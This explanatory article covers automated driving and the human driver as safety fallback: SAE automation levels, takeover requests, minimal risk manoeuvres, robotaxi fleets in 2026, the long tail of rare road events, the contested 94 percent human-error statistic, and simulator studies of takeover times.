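# Human drivers as the safety fallback in automated driving, and what is lost when the driver is removed

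## Who takes over when automated driving fails

Automated driving means that hardware and software do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. In ordinary cars the technology assists a driver who stays in charge, while robotaxis and some trucks now run with nobody at the wheel. The two differ most in what engineers call the fallback, meaning who or what acts when the automation breaks down or meets conditions it cannot handle. For most of the history of the car, the fallback needed no name because dealing with a burst tyre, a flooded underpass or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way down a one-way street was understood to be part of the driver's job.

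The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. Its central term, the driving task, means the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to what appears there. The task also includes planning manoeuvres and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals and gestures, but not deciding where and when to go. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can do this whole task while engaged. Nearly every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. One of SAE's examples works only on motorways with fully controlled access, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings.

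SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, according to who does which part of the work.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Performs the fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
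| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

### One failed sensor, level by level

Suppose that a car is travelling at speed on a motorway and a forward-facing sensor stops working.

At Level 0, a failure changes little because the driver is already steering and watching the road. The car may lose a warning chime or its automatic emergency braking, which SAE classes as Level 0 because it steps in only for a moment.

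At Levels 1 and 2, the driver must act at once. SAE gives the example of a Level 1 steering feature whose camera fails, so that it can no longer detect lane markings reliably. The feature displays a message on the centre console and switches itself off at the same moment. The driver gets no grace period because they are supposed to have been watching all along, even at Level 2, where the system handles both steering and speed. A chart for the general public from SAE International (2022) makes clear that a person using such features is still the driver, even when not touching the pedals.

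At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, and the person in the driver's seat becomes a fallback-ready user, who need not watch the road but must drive on request. In SAE's example, a radar fails. The ADS issues a takeover request ("request to intervene" in the standard), slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds while the person gets back to the controls. Experiments on takeover times test how long people actually need. If nobody responds, the car may brake to a controlled stop in its lane and turn on the hazard lamps. SAE calls this last safeguard a failure mitigation strategy. It classes the strategy as a function of the vehicle rather than the ADS, and the levels of automation do not cover it.

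At Level 4 the people in the car are passengers and have no role in driving. If the trip cannot or should not continue, the ADS must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The automatic manoeuvre intended to reach this state is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. In one SAE example, a car that has a failure at motorway speed leaves the active lanes before it stops. In another, a spare computing module takes over from a broken one. Manufacturers may even prevent passengers from taking control, on the grounds that doing so reduces the risk of a crash. Level 5 works the same way, but on any road that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive.

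A minimal risk manoeuvre can leave the car in an unsafe position. Depending on the fault and the road, the least risky option may be to stop in the current lane, which SAE allows. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) stress in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that such a stop can carry unacceptable risk. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the reaction time of the vehicle behind, and concluded that the manoeuvre could be considered unsafe under their assumptions. The terminology is also still changing. An amendment proposed in May 2026 to a draft UN regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated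 risk condition" in part of one table.

According to SAE International, a level expresses the manufacturer's design intention, and no complete set of tests can establish it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the fallback-ready user, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when it carries a safety driver (a trained employee who supervises the automation and intervenes). The table therefore shows who or what is supposed to take over. Determining whether that person is awake or that system is capable requires evidence from actual use.

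### Supervising and being on call

Between Level 2 and Level 3, the human's job changes from supervising the system to being on call. A Level 2 driver must monitor the system and correct its mistakes, whether or not an alarm sounds. If adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead) lets the gap shrink in a bend, the driver should notice and brake. A Level 3 user doesn't have to monitor the system, but must respond when alerted. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having monitored it.

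The fallback-ready user must respond to requests to take over and also to malfunctions that anyone in the driver's seat would feel. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should take over even if no request appears on the display. But SAE does not expect the user to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror, because the automated driving system can drive without the mirror.

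The current edition of SAE International's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, published in September 2026, has new one-line descriptions that emphasize this contrast. The Level 2 description includes the words "continual driver supervision necessary", while the Level 3 description calls for human driving "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions.

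A Level 2 driver must detect failures as well as respond to them, whereas at Level 3 the ADS monitors its own performance and the human only has to respond. The difference matters when an error triggers no alert and nobody can feel it, such as when the system misreads an object ahead with full confidence. A Level 2 driver has a duty to catch that error. Nobody in a Level 3 car has that duty, although an attentive user might happen to notice. Level 3 therefore requires less of the human and much more of the system, which must drive competently and also recognise when it is about to stop doing so.

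Motoring organisations worry about how this division of labour will be presented to the public. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving, and that regulators need one clear account of what a "fallback user" does. It also says nobody should underestimate the demands on people who have to supervise.

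### Three kinds of trouble

The simplest failures are those in which part of the vehicle breaks, such as a dead camera, a crashed computer, a burst tyre or a sticking brake. SAE describes how a faulty brake caliper that makes the car pull to the left is handled at two levels of automation. At Level 2, the driver notices the drift and either corrects it or switches off the driving automation feature. At Level 4, the ADS has to detect the drift, correct it and continue in a restricted "limp-home" mode until it can stop.

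A vehicle can also leave its design domain while working normally. A feature built for traffic jams may reach the end of the jam, or one that depends on visible lane lines may reach a stretch where they have worn away. The boundary is not sharp, and the ADS determines when to issue a takeover request. In SAE's example, the system bridges a short gap in the markings by using its map and following the car in front, and issues a request only when the lines are missing for longer.

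An automated car can also meet a situation that no designer foresaw and be unable to handle it, even though nothing has broken and the car is on a road and in weather it was built for. SAE's definition of the fallback lists only two triggers, a system failure and an exit from the design domain, so it does not cover this case. The standard does mention it elsewhere, under remote assistance, as "a situation it cannot manage". One example there is an object in the lane that seems too large to drive over but turns out to be an empty bag.

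Whether an event falls inside or outside the design domain can depend on how the manufacturer defined that domain, so identical roadworks may be inside one system's domain and outside another's. SAE gives an example of unannounced roadworks inside the domain, while Brettin and colleagues use a construction site as their standard example of a place outside it.

A human driver handles faults, domain exits and unforeseen situations without first sorting them into types. The distinction matters for an automated system because it can check for faults by comparing sensors, and for domain exits by comparing the car's position with a map. It has no comparable check for a situation that nobody thought to describe. The system may stop, which at least makes the problem visible, or it may drive on as if nothing were unusual. How often this happens is hard to know in advance because nobody anticipated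 the situation. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* that researchers and practitioners agree that current systems cannot realistically handle every traffic situation that a driver in the vehicle can.

Companies fill part of that gap with remote staff. In remote assistance, a person gives the ADS information or advice while it keeps driving. In the case of the bag, a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees what the object is and tells the system to proceed. In remote driving, a person directly controls the steering, braking or acceleration from a distance. A remote driver can perform the fallback, but in SAE's terms a remote assistant cannot, because the ADS must still be able to stop the car on its own.

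Shi and colleagues found that researchers don't apply the two definitions consistently, using different names for the same remote task and the same name for different tasks. Some researchers add a category for actions that are neither advice nor driving, such as ordering a stop or releasing a halted car. Shi and colleagues propose looking at how the vehicle's system processes what the remote person sends. Training standards are only beginning to emerge. In August, AVSC (2026), an industry consortium affiliated with SAE, published guidance on preparing remote assistants.

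A vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat may be Level 3 rather than Level 4. SAE allows the fallback-ready user to sit in an office, ready to respond to a takeover request sent over a wireless link.

### Who runs driverless vehicles in late 2026

The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 1 September 2026 it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, expanding its commercial driverless service to 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo does not publish a breakdown of its fleet by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites one compiled by Bloomberg. It lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and more than 300 in Austin, with smaller numbers in other cities, down to a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver. Together, the listed cities have at least 3,600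 cars, over half of them in California.

That fits the figure of roughly 4,000 for October in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The plan in the title, which has an interim goal of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the news site Semafor, so it is best read as an ambition.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, its highest monthly total there, according to data from the state's regulator reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so on those miles nobody is aboard even to report that something looks wrong.

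These numbers cover only Waymo, which has several American competitors, and they are no guide to the robotaxi fleets in China or to driverless trucks.

Regulators are adapting rules that assume a vehicle has a driver. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international one. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and, UN News (2026) reports, must keep monitoring them once they are on the road.

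Two days later the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed letting manufacturers leave the brake pedal out of vehicles that have no manual controls. Onboard systems would have to do the braking, and a link that could only send brake commands from outside the vehicle would not qualify. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions the safety argument that a passenger might press the pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the ADS. By that argument, human access to the brake, historically a safeguard, would be a hazard in these vehicles.

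Once the pedal is removed, nobody in the vehicle can take over, however alert or willing. The ADS takes on the driving task and the duty to stop. But drivers also did things that neither term covers well, such as reading a police officer's hand signals or helping a passenger who has fallen ill. Each of these functions raises the question of what, if anything, has replaced the driver and how well the replacement works.

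## How human drivers handle unusual situations

People tend to call it common sense when a driver copes well with a police officer's hand signals or a flooded underpass. The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*, a 2021 essay by the AI entrepreneur Steve Shwartz, gives everyday examples. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street looks out for the child chasing it, and one who sees the car ahead swerving suspects its driver is drunk or texting. Driving schools do not and could not teach such cases one by one.

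"Common sense" is too vague a term for comparing human drivers with computers, because it covers several abilities, and a driver or a computer may have some without the others.

### A cable across the road

A storm has just passed over a two-lane country road. A cable hangs from a leaning pole, lies across both lanes and disappears into the long grass on the verge. A local resident in a dressing gown is waving cars back, and there are no cones or police. A driver comes round the bend and stops, with a van close behind.

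The driver can see only a few metres of cable but assumes it continues into the grass, where it may be touching a wire fence and making that live too. Psychologists call the simplest form of this knowledge object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when nobody can see them. Engineers can build a system that keeps tracking a cyclist who has passed behind a lorry, but expecting the fence to be live also requires knowing that cables carry electricity and metal conducts it.

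The man would wave his arms in much the same way if he wanted a lift or had recognised a neighbour, so the driver infers his intention from the dressing gown, the weather and the way he keeps glancing at the ground behind him.

Police officers, roadworkers and traffic guards may override the ordinary rules of the road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists the cues drivers use to recognise them: uniforms, hand gestures, flashing lights, barricades and temporary signs. The paper takes this skill from earlier research and does not measure how often drivers get it right. A resident who waves drivers away from a road has no legal power to close it and offers only a gesture, so drivers have to decide whether to believe him. Most would obey him, because he has an obvious reason to wave and nothing to gain by lying. If a police officer then arrives and gives different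 instructions, her instructions take priority over his.

Turning back may mean crossing a solid centre line, which traffic law forbids in many places. A sensible driver checks that nothing is coming and crosses it. US aviation regulations allow this kind of judgement by letting a pilot depart from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. A driver may also decide against something the rules allow, such as driving on over the cable, which no sign at the scene forbids. Drivers also use judgement to work out which lane a sign applies to. Fraunhofer's *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do* gives the example of a 50 mph sign between a motorway's main road and an exit lane, which drivers understand applies to the exit. A car on the main road that applied the limit to its own lane would slow down in fast traffic for no reason.

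The road is too narrow for an easy turn, so the driver decides to reverse to a farm gate and turn there, but the van is in the way. The driver switches on the hazard lights, catches the van driver's eye in the mirror and points backwards with a thumb. The van driver raises a hand and starts to reverse. In about two seconds, without speaking, each has learned what the other is going to do.

A driver does all this at once, and a mistake in any part can undermine the rest. If a car's software identified the cable correctly but classified the man as a pedestrian about to cross, the car would stop and wait for him to cross, even though he was waiting for it to leave.

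### The long tail

That exact combination of cable, dressing gown and van may never occur again. Developers of driverless cars call the wider problem the long tail. A graph of road situations ranked by how often they occur would start with a high peak for common events, such as the car ahead braking or a light turning red, followed by a very long tail of events that hardly ever happen. There are so many of these rare events that meeting one of them is common, and developers cannot think of them all. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, gives the examples of a person in fancy dress and a person carrying a box so large that the car's software fails to recognise a person at all.

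A large fleet drives so many miles that it can often meet events a human driver meets once in a lifetime. By the end of 2025 Waymo's cars had covered 171 million miles, which the company equated with about 200 lifetimes of driving, or about 855,000 miles each, as Sherwood News reported. The driverless total reached 271.3 million miles, or about 317 lifetimes, by the end of June 2026, and the fleet was adding around 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, an event that a driver meets once in a lifetime, on average, would come up about 58 times a quarter, or every day and a half. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, puts the pace in late November 2026 at 6 million miles a week, which would bring the event up about once a day.

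The table extends the calculation to rarer events. If events occur independently at a steady average rate, a driver's chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the number expected over the distance driven.

| How often the event occurs, on average | Chance that one driver ever meets it | How often the fleet meets it, at 6 million miles a week | Chance that the fleet had met it by June 2026 |
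|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a lifetime of driving | 63% | Once a day | Almost 100% |
| Once in 100 lifetimes | 1% | Once in 14 weeks | 96% |
| Once in 10,000 lifetimes | 0.01% | Once in 27 years | 3% |

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of event that each occur once in 100 lifetimes. A driver will meet about ten of these events in a lifetime, probably all of different kinds, while the fleet will meet about ten a day. The events in the bottom row are a harder problem for engineers, because by June 2026 the fleet had probably never met 97 in every 100 kinds that rare. If there are many such kinds, its cars will keep encountering events that are new to the whole fleet.

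Real events are spread less evenly over time than in the formula. A storm can bring down forty cables in one night, and then none may fall for years. A robotaxi company can avoid some rare situations by choosing which streets its cars drive on and in what weather. Shwartz gives the example of a slow shuttle on a company campus, which encounters few unexpected situations and does little harm when it does.

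A fleet has one clear advantage in rare situations: engineers can study what happened to one car and change the software in all of them. A person who encounters the cable has no experience with it and will probably never encounter it again. Shwartz doubted that such fixes could ever catch up, because nobody knew how to build common sense into a computer and so developers would have to anticipate every case. That described the technology better in 2021 than it does now. Tandon and colleagues point to newer systems that learn the whole task from sensors to steering, or that reason about a scene, though they add that rare scenes remain scarce in training data. After Waymo suspended freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, following incidents with roadworks and police cars, dpa-AFX's *Waymo stoppt autonome Fahrten auf US-Autobahnen* (2026) cited critics who say the software lacks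 human judgement in some unusual situations.

### The recoveries that nobody records

Police and insurers record crashes, but no database records the driver who turns around at a farm gate and goes home, perhaps preventing an accident. El Español gives Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on the same streets as its cars as 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles. Nobody knows how many awkward situations drivers resolved between those crashes.

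Aviation researchers have gone furthest in trying to count such moments. The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) starts from a story about the statistician Abraham Wald. In the Second World War, Allied planners wanted to armour their aircraft where returning planes had the most bullet holes. Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Unlike Wald's sample, which lacked the failures, aviation's safety records mostly lack the successes, because investigators study the rare accident closely but hardly look at the millions of flights on which a crew noticed something and dealt with it.

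Holbrook and colleagues cite a review of airline operations that found that crews had to intervene because of aircraft malfunctions on 20 percent of flights. In most cases they recovered so smoothly that nothing else happened. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the North American pilots' union ALPA, combines that share with the worldwide accident record for jets from 2007 to 2016, which shows about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. Crews would have intervened on about 126,000 of those flights. Human error contributes to up to 80 percent of accidents, and dividing by 0.8 gives the article's figure of more than 157,000 pilot interventions for every accident involving human error.

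The ratio counts interventions, but many of the malfunctions that prompted them might have ended harmlessly if the crew had done nothing. The inputs are also rough. Holbrook's slides present the estimate as a thought experiment and give the share of accidents involving human error as 70 to 80 percent. At 70 percent, the ratio would be about 180,000 to 1. The ratio still shows that counting only accidents badly misrepresents what pilots do.

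Pilots do much of their good work before anything goes wrong. In flight recordings, Holbrook and colleagues found a crew that reset its speed early to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. No alarm sounded, so a conventional safety review would have found nothing to examine. Pilots and air traffic controllers told the researchers that they don't report such things because adapting to small disturbances is their job. Even when data exist, they can be hard to interpret. Across more than 10 million arrivals at US airports, only 12.4 percent of flights fully kept to the published height and route. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding storms and others may have been careless, but the flight tracks alone don't show which.

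Airline pilots work in pairs, use checklists and practise regularly in simulators, while many motorists pass one driving test in their youth and never take another. The problems they face also differ, since a failed hydraulic pump has little in common with a man in a dressing gown on the road. The nearest road equivalent of the aviation work is the naturalistic driving study, in which researchers put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and record near-crashes as well as crashes. These studies mostly detect near-crashes that involve hard braking or a sharp swerve. They still miss the driver who sees a ball, realises a child may follow it and eases off the accelerator in good time.

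### The same cable, a worse driver

The encounter on the country road could end differently with another driver, or with the same driver on a bad night. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) sorts drivers' mistakes into types, using a survey of 5,470 crashes that investigators examined at the scene between 2005 and 2007. A driver approaching the cable could make any of these types of mistake.

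Recognition errors were the most common type, accounting for about 41 percent of the crashes in which investigators pointed to the driver. For example, a driver looking at a phone might never see the cable. Decision errors made up another 33 percent. Here the driver might see the resident but dismiss him as a crank and keep driving too fast to stop on a wet road. In performance errors, which made up 11 percent, the driver might notice the cable late, oversteer and go into the ditch. This is probably the survey's closest category to what people mean by panic. Another 7 percent of these drivers failed to act at all, most often because they had fallen asleep.

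The abilities that help a driver at the cable can also cause harm. At a flooded underpass, the driver knows that the road continues under the water, has used it every day for years and has just watched another car get through. Reasoning from these facts is sensible in everyday driving, but the driver can't tell from them how deep the water is. Everyday assumptions can also mislead drivers at a junction where a power cut has put out the traffic lights. They have to work out who goes first by glance and gesture, often in the dark, when they can't see each other's faces. One driver may assume that the bigger road still has priority while another assumes that everybody will stop.

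Drink, drugs, illness and sleep can take away all of these abilities at once. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, reexamined the case files of the same survey and attributed 10 percent of the crashes to an incapacitated driver. Such a driver would make a poor fallback, and some of the people on the road on any given night are in that state. An estimated 39,345 people died in US motor vehicle crashes in 2024, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Legis1.

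Most crashes don't involve anything as unusual as a fallen cable, so these percentages don't measure how well people handle rare events. Crash records omit both the drivers who turned back and those who drove over the cable without crashing, so they might make human drivers seem better or worse at handling such events than they are.

### What the 94 percent figure measures

The best-known number in the debate comes from the same survey. NHTSA used to state on its website that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", and presented automated vehicles as a way to remove human error. According to Visual Expert, a site on human factors, an earlier American study, from 1979, found a similar figure of 92.6 percent.

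In the survey, investigators assigned the "critical reason" to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, with a margin of error of 2.2 points either way. They assigned it to vehicles in about 2 percent and to the environment in another 2 percent or so, and the reason was unknown in the rest. The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. It is often the last failure in a chain, and investigators normally named one per crash. In its summary, NHTSA warns readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault.

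A car might slide off a wet bend because the road surface is poor, the tyres are worn, a warning sign is missing and the driver is going a little too fast. An investigator who can record only one cause may well choose the driver's speed. The survey was also unlikely to detect many vehicle faults, because investigators inferred them mainly from the outside of the vehicles and did not inspect them in detail. They could see worn tyres this way, but might miss a fault inside the steering.

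Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport disasters, argues in Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) that the figure excuses the planners, engineers and regulators who shape the conditions for a crash. She also says that companies developing automated vehicles had used it to claim that their cars would simply fix the problem. NHTSA removed the number from its materials within days of an earlier interview in which she criticised it. The industry has since made the same argument without the number. In June 2025 Jeff Farrah, the head of its American trade association, told Congress in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2025) that autonomous vehicles are positioned to reduce crashes significantly "by removing opportunities for human error".

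Even if drivers caused 94 percent of crashes, replacing them would not prevent 94 percent, because automated vehicles can also make driving errors. IIHS researchers estimated how many crashes would remain. They assumed that every vehicle drives itself, with perfect sensors and no breakdowns, but takes the same risks that people take. Such vehicles would avoid the crashes due purely to failures of perception (23 percent) and those due to incapacitated drivers (10 percent), about a third in total. The rest involved wrong predictions, bad decisions or clumsy execution, and might still happen. According to Fudzilla, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes self-driving companies, replied that automated cars would also obey speed limits and traffic laws, which would raise the avoidable share to 72 percent on the study's own figures.

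The two sides disagree mainly about design. If a company programs its cars to obey the speed limit and slow down near crowds, the higher figure is more reasonable, although passengers in a hurry may object. IIHS itself concludes that designers will have to put safety ahead of what riders want. Both figures assume that the technology works flawlessly, so they are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

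Both also count only crashes that happened, not those that drivers prevented. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers in a city get into 1,000 dangerous situations and crash in ten of them, and that investigators attribute nine of those crashes to the driver. An automated system replaces the drivers and avoids all nine. If it also mishandles 2 percent of the 990 situations that drivers handled safely, it adds about 20 crashes, and the city has about twice as many as before. If it mishandles only 0.2 percent, it adds about two, and crashes fall by about 70 percent. Investigators attributed 90 percent of the original crashes to drivers in both cases, so that percentage isn't enough to predict whether automation will increase or reduce crashes.

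Only a comparison of actual crash rates can do that. The results so far are favourable for Waymo's driverless cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that they had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile of the kind people report to police than human drivers had in the same areas and years.

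## Why people make poor backups for automation

The driver who came upon the fallen cable had been driving for some time, so they already knew that the road was wet, that a van was close behind and how well the car was braking. Someone who has been watching an automated system drive, or reading while it drives, must deal with the cable without much of that knowledge. Decades of research suggest that people do this badly, and that they can get worse at it as the automation improves.

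### The hardest moments, with the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about industrial plants where computers handled routine control while human operators monitored them and stepped in when something went wrong. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks the designers don't know how to automate. Automating the easy parts of the job also makes the remaining parts harder for the operators, she argued.

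One reason is that physical skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become a novice again. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and the process swings around the target. A takeover usually happens because something is already wrong, so it calls for more skill than normal operation.

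Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who run a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. She also cited laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so monitoring may not keep the picture up to date. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

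Bainbridge's essay draws on studies of plant operators and pilots, so it can't settle how motorists behave. A road offers more to look at than a steady dial, but a plant operator often has a supervisor to call and several minutes to work out what is happening. Many motorway emergencies develop within a few seconds. For failures that fast, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She thought engineers should not build a plant if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. A car buyer, however, can usually switch on driving automation without any training.

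If people pay less attention to a more reliable system, improving the system can make it and its supervisor less safe together. Suppose a hypothetical system makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance, and its supervisor catches 95 of them. If engineers halve the errors to 50 and the supervisor relaxes and catches only 80 percent, the number missed doubles from five to ten. If engineers instead cut the errors to ten, a supervisor who caught only half would miss five, the same number as at the start. The middle stage is the most dangerous in this example because the system works well enough for the supervisor to relax but still needs supervision.

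### Taking over at 120 km/h

A Level 3 car may be travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway, with its fallback-ready user looking at a tablet, when it issues a takeover request because of a crash in the lane ahead. At that speed, the car covers 33 metres every second.

A driver asked to take over first has to notice the request and look up. Drivers in simulators typically look at the road within about a second and have their hands on the wheel within about two. Understanding the scene takes longer, because they must work out what is ahead, beside and behind them before deciding whether to brake or change lanes. Researchers often define takeover time as the time until the first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way down. This measure excludes the time the driver then needs to bring the car under stable control.

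Gold, Damböck and colleagues (*Take over!*, 2013) tested this situation in a BMW driving simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees did a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console while the car drove itself. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and would alert them if they needed to take over. After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon lit up as the vehicle in front swerved, revealing an accident in their lane. The accident was 5 seconds away for half of the drivers and 7 seconds away for the other half. Another group drove the same route by hand, with no warning tone.

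| Drivers who had been using automation | 5 seconds available | 7 seconds available |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 |
| Distance to the accident at 120 km/h | 167 m | 233 m |
| Average time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| The same for drivers who drove by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

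Drivers with less time to take over reacted sooner but generally less well. Some stopped in the lane unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Even those with 7 seconds put about three times as much force on the tyres as people who had been driving all along. Most drivers who changed lanes used the mirror, but only a minority looked over their shoulder. The simulated lane was empty, but on a real motorway a car in the blind spot could have turned some of these manoeuvres into collisions.

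A rough calculation shows how long the drivers could wait before braking. Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v*, can brake at a steady rate *a*, and is *T* seconds from the obstacle when the request comes. To stop in time, the driver must start braking within *T* − *v*/2*a* seconds. For hard braking on a dry road, at 8 m/s², that is about 2.9 seconds in the 5-second condition and 4.9 seconds in the 7-second condition. The average driver in the 5-second group had less than a second to spare, and a driver slower by more than that would have had to steer around the obstacle.

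The study was small, and its drivers were young employees of a carmaker, with an average age of about 28. The manual comparison group for the 5-second condition had only five drivers with usable data. The sizes of the differences are therefore uncertain, though their direction fits the rest of the research.

Drivers may also steer more clumsily after taking over. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, notes that where people look guides their hands when they steer, and that automatic steering breaks this link. It also describes an earlier experiment in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle drifted further sideways and came closer to a collision than drivers who had been steering all along.

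### How long is long enough

The largest meta-analysis of takeover experiments is by Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019). *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives what appear to be the main figures from that meta-analysis. Across 520 results, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Manufacturers' reports on 1,143 takeovers gave a shorter average of 1.14 seconds, but a test driver who is already watching the road has fewer steps to go through before taking over.

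The average takeover time is a poor basis for a deadline. Liang and colleagues note that a sizeable minority of drivers usually need much longer than the mean. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, there was no emergency and drivers could take over at their own pace. The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show* reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower when they had another task to do. Some of that time was probably choice, since nothing forced them to hurry, but it still suggests how long people take when they want to feel ready.

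| Takeover time | Seconds | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest self-paced takeover | 1.9 | 63 m |
| Average across 520 results | 2.72 | 91 m |
| Slowest self-paced takeover | 25.7 | 857 m |

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping on motorways, requires a car to wait at least 10 seconds after an unanswered takeover request before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre, although it may start at once after a severe failure. At 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres in that time. Ten seconds is several times longer than the average driver needs to take over, but shorter than the slowest people in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed. The rule also doesn't guarantee that a hazard will be at least 10 seconds away. If an obstacle appears closer than that, the automated system has to deal with it while the person is still preparing to take over.

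Researchers disagree about how much time to give drivers to take over. Many experiments have used 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite work suggesting that this is too short for most drivers in real conditions. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that the review could compare, drivers needed 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended budgets left them another 6 seconds, for a total of nearly 9 seconds, close to the UN minimum. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, so more time isn't always better. The review favours budgets that adapt to the driver and the road, but the car would then have to predict how long a particular driver will take.

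Recent experiments often allow less time than that. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (2025) gave drivers 4 or 5 seconds at speeds of up to 100 km/h. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (August 2026) used 5 seconds, on the grounds that this is enough to start a response without encouraging people to rely too much on the system. Starting a response is easier than completing a safe lane change, which may explain much of the disagreement. By contrast, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) tested people who had been allowed to sleep in a seat reclined to 45 degrees. The simulated car raised the seat, sounded repeated warnings and gave them 30 seconds before it stopped.

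Real cars may give drivers far less notice than they got in any of these experiments. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), researchers drove two vehicles into situations that their lane control could not handle. On average, one car issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. That is about a fifth of the average takeover time, so a driver who waited for the warning would almost certainly have taken over too late.

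### Watching the hazard and still hitting it

Takeover experiments mostly test people who have stopped watching the road. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to keep watching, which removes the first steps of the takeover. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all at Volvo Cars, tested whether watching is enough in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). They had 106 people supervise highly reliable automation as they drove on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to act to avoid it.

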